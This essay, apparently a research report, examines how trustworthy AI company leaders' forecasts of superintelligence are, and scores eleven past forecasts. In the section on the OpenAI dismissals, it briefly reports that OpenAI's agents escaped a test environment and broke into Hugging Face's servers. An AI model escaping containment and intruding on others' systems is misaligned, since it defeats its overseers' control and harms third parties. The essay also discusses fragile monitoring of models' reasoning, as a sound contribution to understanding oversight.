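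Discovery Loop is an example of a new laboratory that depends on other companies. Jeff Dean and three other well-known Google researchers launched it in August 2026 to automate research. Google is a founding investor and supplies its cloud computing. FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to use other companies' frontier models for years, and its median forecast for when Discovery Loop will have its own is January 2038.

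Automation could still help outsiders in a few ways. Agents might discover the efficient method that Byrnes expects, and a small laboratory that learned of it could use it cheaply. The leaders run the most agents, so they would be most likely to find it, but they would have to keep it from leaking to preserve their advantage. Agents also can't yet build data centers or manufacture chips. If the leaders ran short of compute for experiments, having more automated researchers would help them less than it seems.

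FutureSearch concludes that anyone investing in the new laboratories is betting against AI that improves itself, since such AI would let OpenAI or Anthropic finish first. This goes too far, because investors can make money even if their laboratory never builds superintelligence first. Meta, for example, reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025. The argument is more convincing about which laboratory will get there first. If language models can soon take over most AI research, a newcomer that needs until 2031 to train a competitive model will be too late.

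## What do builders know that others do not, and what distorts their forecasts?

Builders know how their unreleased models perform, which experiments have failed and what they will try next. This should help them forecast the next year or so of AI progress. It helps much less with forecasting superintelligence, which nobody has built. Builders also have reasons to expect superintelligence too soon, or to predict it sooner than they really expect it. People outside the companies have biases too, and they usually know less.

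### Unreleased models and failed experiments

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model that it hadn't released. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Anyone at OpenAI who saw this work in September could have forecast the state of AI mathematics at the end of the year much better than an equally skilled outsider, who could judge only from released models. Most of that advantage disappeared when OpenAI published the manuscripts.

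OpenAI's staff also knew how often the model had failed. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), it had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on about 9% of them. Companies don't always reveal how many attempts their models made. Outsiders have that figure here, but they can't read the other 3,600 or so attempts to see whether the model nearly succeeded or got nowhere, which would be a good clue to what the next model will do.

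Anthropic's secrecy about its own research suggests that inside information is valuable. The outside evaluator METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up that research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists what METR saw, including performance data for unreleased models, staffing data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

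Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers.

But even full access wouldn't have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR reported that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

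Each builder also knows only its own secrets. An OpenAI researcher may know little more than a well-informed outsider about Anthropic's next model, and a forecast of when *anyone* will build superintelligence depends on every serious builder. Private information goes out of date quickly. Knowing about a model that will come out in three months helps a lot in forecasting next spring, but not in forecasting 2035.

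### Forecasts that are partly plans

Builders decide what to attempt, so their forecasts are partly statements of what they intend to do. If an outsider sees a 60% chance that a company will try a much larger training run next year, and a 50% chance that such a run would produce some new ability, the outsider should put the chance of the new ability at 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Without knowing more than the outsider about whether the method works, a manager who has already reserved the chips can say 50%, and one who has just cancelled the run can say nearly zero.

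A forecast can also help make itself come true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Chipmakers adopted it as a schedule because each feared falling behind, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An early date for AGI could also attract the money and people needed to meet it.

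This only works if the goal is achievable by then. Chipmakers had a fairly good idea of how to make transistors smaller, but nobody knows whether present methods lead to superintelligence. A builder's forecast is therefore most trustworthy when it is about something the company controls, such as the number of chips it will use.

### Doing the work and talking about it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it, without being able to do it oneself.

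Collins had acquired interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics by spending decades among its researchers. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same written questions, and nine other physicists from the field tried to tell which was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two thought Collins was.

An engineer who trains frontier models has contributory expertise, while a policy analyst or forecaster who talks to such engineers regularly may have interactional expertise. The engineer is more likely to notice that a high test score came from a narrow fix, or that a promising method keeps failing on larger models. But a forecaster who understands the field can ask engineers at several companies about such problems, whereas a pundit with neither kind of expertise won't know what to ask.

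Contributory expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that someone can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. Nobody has contributory expertise in building superintelligence. The nearest thing is experience with today's models, which is most relevant if superintelligence will come from improving them. If Steven Byrnes and Yann LeCun are right that it needs a different kind of AI, engineers at the largest laboratories may be only slightly better than informed outsiders at predicting when it will come.

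People can misjudge even their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's Joel Becker and colleagues asked 16 experienced software developers to do 246 real tasks, and allowed AI tools on a random half of them. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason for caution about what staff report.

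Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in its February 2026 report on the risks from automating its research. In a review that May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

### Money, staff and political influence

A company can benefit from predicting that superintelligence will come soon, even if the prediction turns out to be wrong. Investors will pay more for shares in a company that seems about to automate most work, and ambitious researchers will want to join it.

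Forecasts can also help builders lobby. In a March 2025 submission to the US government on AI policy, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" (cited by Sarma and colleagues). Anthropic also asked the government for tighter export controls on chips and much more electricity for AI. Both requests make sense if the forecast is right, but they would have helped Anthropic even if it was wrong.

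In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that warnings about superintelligence serve the same purpose as promises of it, calling them "politics masked as predictions". In his view, executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as the only people able to prevent it, and distract politicians from current harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers.

This is a reasonable explanation of why a company might advertise the dangers of its own product, but it doesn't explain everyone who gives such warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. It also doesn't show that the warnings are false, since a company's motive for making a claim only weakens the claim as evidence.

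Builders sometimes have reasons to play down their progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

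METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that sets its own threshold has some incentive to conclude that it hasn't reached it yet, and outsiders who assume that builders always exaggerate will miss this incentive to understate progress.

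### Who chooses to build AI

People who think superintelligence is impossible, or a century away, are unlikely to spend their careers trying to build it. Suppose 1,000 engineers have the same information, and their estimates of when AGI will arrive range from 2028 to 2080. If only the 100 with the earliest estimates join AGI companies, those companies will be full of people who expect AGI soon, even though they know nothing that the other 900 don't. Agreement among a laboratory's staff that AGI is near is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

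This selection could also be a reason to trust builders' forecasts. Some people joined OpenAI in its early years because they expected larger neural networks to keep getting better, and they were largely right. If the people who best understood AI joined the companies, their optimism would partly result from that understanding. It's hard to tell from outside how much of the difference in optimism between builders and others comes from insight and how much from temperament.

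Selection also shapes most other groups of forecasters. 80,000 Hours notes that the people who forecast AGI on Metaculus seem unusually interested in AI. Safety organisations attract people who worry about AI, and some academics stayed out of AI companies because they doubted the companies' methods.

### The planning fallacy

Even honest and well-informed builders may underestimate how long their work will take. People tend to do this with their own projects even when they know that similar projects have run late, a tendency called the planning fallacy.

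Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested this in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). In their first study, 37 psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as well as it possibly could, and if everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

| | Average time | Students who finished by then |
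|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Ordinary prediction | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Worst case | 48.6 days | 49% |
| Actual result | 55.5 days | |

The average thesis took a week longer than the average worst-case estimate. So asking builders for a cautious estimate may not remove the bias, because they may not imagine enough delays.

Another of the studies suggests why. Students described their thoughts aloud while they made a prediction, and about three-quarters of those thoughts were about their plans for the task, while only about 7% were about their past experience. When they remembered missing a deadline, they tended to blame something unusual that had little to do with the next project.

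Predictions improved when students had to use their past experience. In a fourth study, on a short computer assignment, about 30% of students in the ordinary group finished by the time they had predicted. About 60% did among students who first recalled when they usually finished such work and then explained how that applied to the assignment.

In the last study, observers predicted when other students would finish. They paid more attention to the students' past records and expected the work to take longer than it did. So people who aren't doing the work may avoid the optimism of those who are, but they can overcorrect.

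The studies are good evidence that a laboratory will tend to miss its own deadlines, but weaker evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. A student knows roughly what writing a thesis involves, but nobody has a list of the steps to superintelligence, and one laboratory's delay doesn't matter much if another succeeds. AI researchers have also often expected particular abilities to arrive later than they did, so adding a fixed number of years to every builder's forecast would be a mistake.

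### What distorts outsiders' forecasts

Many commentators need to attract attention, even though they don't need to raise billions of dollars. "Superintelligence next year" and "AI is a bubble" will both attract more readers than an uncertain forecast of some time in the 2030s.

A forecaster known for one opinion may also find it hard to abandon. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in 2022 and has remained one of the best-known critics of large language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than 20 years, co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Either might be right, but each would have to retract a lot if he changed his mind. Campaign groups also have a financial interest, because their donors usually share their worries.

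Many outside forecasts are also old. For one group of superforecasters, 80,000 Hours had to rely on predictions from 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Those forecasters were good, but they hadn't seen any of the evidence that is most relevant in 2026.

Outsiders can usually change a forecast without upsetting investors, but they aren't always as independent as they look. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't learn of this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

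Outsiders may also find it easier to take the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar projects turned out. The inside view starts from the details of the project itself, as the students did with their theses. But it is hard to choose the right comparison for AI. DARPA's failed programme of the 1980s suggests a long wait, while the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which suggests a shorter one. An outsider can therefore pick whichever comparison supports what they already believed.

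### How much a claim should change a forecast

Bayes's rule can be used to calculate how much a forecaster should change an estimate after hearing a builder's claim. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory is within two years of building AGI, under some agreed definition. The laboratory's chief executive then announces that it is. The forecaster needs to estimate how likely the chief executive would be to announce this if it were true, and how likely if it were false.

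Chief executives of laboratories that really are close would nearly always say so, perhaps with a probability of 0.9. But many others would say the same, because they are optimistic or want to raise money. Suppose that probability is 0.6. The new estimate is then:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%

Suppose that 20 of 100 laboratories are close to building superintelligence. Of those 20, 18 say they are close, and so do 48 of the other 80. Only 18 of the 66 announcements are true.

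Now suppose that the forecaster instead sees the laboratory do something that would be expensive if it weren't close. Laboratories that are close do this with a probability of 0.7, and the others with a probability of 0.2:

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.14 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 47%

The expensive act is stronger evidence than the announcement, even though fewer of the laboratories that are close would do it. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely laboratories that are close are to do something than laboratories that are not, which is 3.5 times for the act and 1.5 times for the announcement.

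| Evidence | Probability if the laboratory is close | Probability if it isn't | New estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It announces that it is close | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| It does something expensive that mainly pays off if it is close | 0.7 | 0.2 | 47% |
| It does something expensive that would pay off anyway | 0.7 | 0.5 | 26% |
| It makes no announcement | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the last row implies that if laboratories that are close nearly always say so, silence is stronger evidence that a laboratory isn't close than an announcement is that it is. This doesn't apply to Safe Superintelligence, which planned its silence from the start.

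Several claims from the same company may also reflect one chief executive's overconfidence, so they should not be treated as independent. An announcement and an expensive act would together raise the estimate to 57% if they were independent, but the second adds much less if the same overconfidence led to both.

### Talk and spending

Technology companies' investment in AI looks like the kind of expensive act that should change a forecast substantially. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, whereas Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

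But most of this spending belongs in the table's third row. Data centres earn money by running today's models, so a company could sensibly build them without expecting superintelligence. It might also build them because it fears falling behind. Sarma and colleagues add that the biggest spenders often predict the earliest dates, so the spending doesn't independently confirm the predictions.

A better test would be an act that makes little sense unless the forecast is true. If a leading laboratory stopped selling its models so that it could use all its chips for research, it would give up billions of dollars in revenue. Safe Superintelligence's single-product plan is a smaller bet of this kind, although its investors bear most of the cost.

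Comparing talk with action is also useful when builders give warnings. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Two months later, AP (2026) summarised METR's findings as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei may well have been sincere, since a company that slowed down alone could lose its place to a rival. But Anthropic risks much less by calling for a slowdown than by slowing down, so the call is weaker evidence of what it expects.

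### Former employees

People who have left a laboratory know a lot about it and can often speak more freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but not that the dates he forecasts are right.

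Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish. If he was right, outsiders who judged OpenAI by its published research were seeing a selection that suited the company.

Former employees' private information goes out of date, and it doesn't make them agree. Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, well over a year after he had last seen OpenAI's unreleased models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who also left in 2024, described AGI as "a decade away" around the same time.

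People who leave a company can also keep an interest in the outcome. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety research, complained that safety there had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024) and went to work for Anthropic, a rival. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). He then published a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and started an investment fund that bets on AI.

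### Evaluators with access

Outside evaluators can see some of what builders see without depending on AI sales, though how much they see and how freely they can write about it vary a great deal. METR's work with Anthropic in the second half of 2026 included a test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, which METR (2026) summarised in September. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed in October, and the study of how much AI was speeding up research followed in November.

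| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten working days with the model | Could edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Review of the misalignment section | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| Study of research speed | Extensive internal data and about 15 staff interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

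METR wasn't paid to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still needs Anthropic's goodwill to get access again. METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is a good reason to take its conclusions seriously.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it doesn't depend on AI companies for income. It tests some models before release, but mostly under voluntary agreements, so it too relies on the companies for access.

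An evaluator can also see more than any single builder. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The four companies would not normally show each other their internal evidence, so METR could make comparisons that their own staff couldn't.

Evaluators make some of the builders' private knowledge public when they publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's study of Anthropic led many people to expect fast progress sooner. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) People who changed their forecasts had to rely heavily on METR's judgement because they couldn't see most of the evidence.

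### The OpenAI dismissals

This flow of information depends partly on whether staff feel able to talk to evaluators. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident. OpenAI also asked METR to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) dates the first press report to 1 October.

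OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three but hasn't published the details. It didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

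The researchers dispute this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking information to the press and maintain that they acted within the company's rules as these stood at the time. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
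- Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

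The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without revealing confidential information, and the researchers have their reputations to defend. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders. Korbak and colleagues feared this, and asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations.

The two sides do agree that the ability to monitor models' written reasoning is at risk. The letter quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling it "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". An AI company gains little by admitting this, so the admission is more convincing than a boast would be.

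The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants.

The assessors got less access than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat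 Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

In any case, the programme may not improve forecasts of superintelligence much. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The review could show whether OpenAI's models are safer or more dangerous than the company believes, but a forecaster would learn more from data on research speed like those METR saw at Anthropic.

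## How have AI company leaders' own forecasts turned out?

Leaders of AI companies have mostly been right about what AI would be able to do within a year or so. Their forecasts of when AI would spread through the economy and when it would be smarter than any human have mostly been too early. But only about ten of their best-known forecasts can be checked fairly, which is too few to prove the pattern.

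### Which forecasts to count

A fair test needs a rule for which forecasts to count. A reasonable rule is to include public, dated forecasts by people who were running an AI company, or leading work at one, at the time. Each forecast's deadline must have passed by 5 December 2026, and evidence must be able to show whether it came true.

This rule leaves out some famous claims. The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI quotes Elon Musk saying in 2020 that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, but he didn't start his own laboratory until 2023. The rule also leaves out Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, because his main forecasts are about AGI and their dates are still in the future.

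The rule also leaves out successful forecasts that nobody can date. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that he and his colleagues had predicted around 2019 that within five years AI models would be earning billions of dollars and helping people write code. That happened, but the evidence for the prediction is his own memory. Excluding it probably makes builders look like worse forecasters than they are, because their early bet on larger models was arguably their most important forecast.

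Selection is a bigger problem in most published collections of AI predictions. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 predictions by 30 people, including six by Musk. It includes only failures, so it can't show how often anyone was right. All but two of the 44 were too optimistic, but pessimists often avoid giving a deadline. In April 2022, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the coding tool Copilot was "still very far from being able to create a full program". He gave no date, so a list of missed deadlines can't include his remark, even though Anthropic said less than four years later that Claude had written almost all of its Cowork product.

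AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts successes, but it tracks only the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 predictions, and one of those was right. The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year, similarly says of her own list that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI.

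The investor Air Street grades every forecast in its annual State of AI Report. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Air Street doesn't build AI, so its record doesn't show how well builders forecast, but every AI company could keep and publish a similar one.

Grading can be unfair too. *Boys Who Cried AI* marks Altman wrong for predicting in 2021 that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years. Its reason is that AI still can't do this to a professional standard without human oversight, but Altman hadn't said that it would. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* marks him wrong for saying that AGI "could be" achieved by 2025. Keenable counts a forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as a miss, although he gave probabilities for a range of dates and only the earliest part of that range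 has passed.

### Eleven forecasts and their outcomes

These eleven statements fit the rule. They are prominent examples, and a full search would find more.

| Speaker, date and place | Claim | Kind | Deadline | Outcome | Difficulty of judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton (Google), 2016, conference | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | Capability | 2021 | Missed | Medium: radiologists do many different tasks |
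| Sam Altman (OpenAI), March 2021, essay | Programs will "read legal documents and give medical advice" | Capability | March 2026 | Right | Medium: no standard of quality |
| Elon Musk (xAI), March 2024, post on X | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | AGI or beyond | End of 2025 | Missed | Medium: AI was ahead in some fields |
| Altman, January 2025, essay | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change companies' output | Adoption | End of 2025 | Mixed | Hard: "may" and "materially" are vague |
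| Musk, January 2025, Tesla earnings call | Tesla will offer robotaxi rides in Austin without human supervision | Own product | June 2025 | Missed | Easy |
| Altman, February 2025, University of Tokyo | OpenAI's internal model will be the world's best at programming | Capability | End of 2025 | Right in a major contest | Medium: contests differ |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Adoption | September 2025 | Missed | Medium: he didn't say whose code |
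| Amodei, same event | "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it | Adoption | March 2026 | Missed | Hard: "may" |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), April 2025, podcast | AI will write most of the code for Meta's work on coding agents | Adoption at own company | October 2026 | Not scored | Hard: the figure would have to come from Meta |
| Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic), September 2025, blog | Models can "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Capability | Mid-2026 | Right | Medium: depends on the success rate required |
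| Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI), October 2025, livestream | AI can do research at the level of an intern | Own product | September 2026 | Right by OpenAI's own measurements | Hard: OpenAI graded itself |

Of the ten scored forecasts, four were right, five missed and one was mixed. Three of the four capability forecasts were right, as was one of the two about a company's own products. None of the three adoption forecasts was clearly right, nor was the one forecast about AI smarter than any human.

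These kinds of claim are easy to confuse when grading them. AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton's prediction as failed because the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. But Hinton predicted that AI would *perform better* than radiologists, which it could do without replacing any of them. He was still wrong, because by 2021 AI could match radiologists only on certain narrow tasks. He also advised that "people should stop training radiologists now", and the growth in their numbers shows that this was bad advice.

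### When AI wrote 90% of the code

Amodei's best-known forecast, made on 10 March 2025, was that AI would be writing 90% of code within "three to six months". News reports have sometimes misreported it. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) left out his "may" and had him saying that AI would be writing all code in a year. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) gave the deadline for 90% as six to nine months, which made the forecast look more accurate than it was.

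Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He was answering a question about jobs, so the natural reading is code in general, and on that reading he was clearly wrong. A more generous reading is that he meant code at Anthropic. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI wrote 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it did on many teams, but not uniformly.

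Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked this soon afterwards, using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. It concluded that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. These are the main estimates since then:

| Date | Whose code | Share written by AI | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic | About 50% | Lines merged into shared code, as estimated by Redwood |
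| January 2026 | Anthropic | "pretty much 100%" | An informal statement by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code |
| January 2026 | Most other businesses | About 20–40% | Fortune's estimate |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged into production code |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 90% or more | Leaders' estimate, including scripts and experiments |

Fortune (2026) reported Cherny's statement and a similar one from an OpenAI researcher who posts as "Roon". The figures for May come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which explains why they differ. The lower figure is a conservative estimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and other automated tools produced some of the remaining lines.

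Anthropic therefore probably reached 90% on a broad count by early 2026, and may have reached it on a strict count by mid-year. Its forecast came true there, but several months to a year late. No comparable figures show that it came true at most other companies.

Redwood interprets Amodei's original words as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months. On that reading, his Brier score for the forecast is 0.65², or about 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 that an uninformed guess of 50% would have scored. But this is a single question, and Amodei never gave a percentage for it.

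Redwood was more worried that he said the prediction had come true when it hadn't. It advises against trusting his casual remarks unless something more official backs them up, but praises him for making predictions people can check. That seems fair, since Anthropic was much more careful in the official figures it published in 2026 than he was in interviews.

Programmers could have learned little about their jobs from even a correct forecast about lines of code. Redwood guessed that an engineer whose AI writes 90% of the code becomes less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to write code of little value. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

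### Musk and AI smarter than any human

Musk has predicted superhuman AI several times. A remark he made in 2020 implied that it would arrive in 2025 or earlier. In March 2024 he gave the end of 2025 as the date, according to the Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that he told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund much the same thing a month later. During 2025 he said that superintelligence might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure".

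jessicata calls Musk's prediction "mostly false" because, by the end of 2025, AI could beat every human at some tasks but still failed at others that most people find easy. Defining "smarter" as knowing more facts doesn't save the prediction. AI already met that definition when Musk spoke, so he must have meant something harder.

Musk's record on his own products is no better. Tesla did start its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, but with safety staff in the cars. Keenable lists three earlier forecasts that he missed, including one of a million robotaxis by 2020. His product forecasts may have done much worse than OpenAI's because self-driving cars must cope with other drivers and bad weather.

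### Altman and the year of agents

Altman (2025) made the claim about agents in his January 2025 essay "Reflections". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as booking a trip, rather than just answering a question. Soon afterwards Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started "doing things in the real world for you", like filling in forms and booking hotels.

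Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, treats these claims as failures, and AI Forecast Ledger marks Altman's as missed. That is a little harsh, because programming agents had changed the output of some companies by the end of 2025. At Anthropic, for example, code per engineer had started to climb. Altman also wrote only that this "may" happen. But he was talking about companies in general, and most had seen no material change.

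### Forecasts that were right or too cautious

In Tokyo in February 2025, Altman said an unreleased OpenAI model ranked among the world's 50 best programmers and that he expected it to be first by the end of the year, according to 21CTO's *OpenAI’s Secret Internal Model Rivals Top Programmers*. In September, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems under the rules of the world finals for university programming teams, while the best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the system solved 11 on the first attempt and the hardest on its ninth submission.

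This was only one contest, and in July 2025 a human programmer had beaten OpenAI's entry at the finals of AtCoder, a Japanese competition that uses a different kind of problem. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system has since beaten every human finalist at another AtCoder event too. So Altman's forecast was right or very nearly right, though he had seen a model that outsiders hadn't.

Schrittwieser, a senior researcher at Anthropic, was slightly too cautious when he predicted that models would handle eight-hour tasks by the middle of 2026. In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview did so on tasks of at least 16 hours. The models could reach a 95% success rate only on much shorter tasks.

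Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the intern forecast on a livestream that The Information covered. Eleven months later, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal. *Research acceleration* defines an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is the weakest of the four successes because OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements. OpenAI reported that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

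The table leaves out OpenAI's best example of excessive caution because that forecast's deadline is the end of 2026. In late 2025 the company wrote that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026, but that year's mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, were far larger. Altman's June 2025 forecast that systems with "novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026 has also come true. Adding these two to the score now, a few weeks before Musk's "next year for sure" is due, would make the leaders' record look better than it is.

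### How much ten forecasts can show

Four successes out of ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74% (95% confidence interval), so the total shows very little about how often leaders are right.

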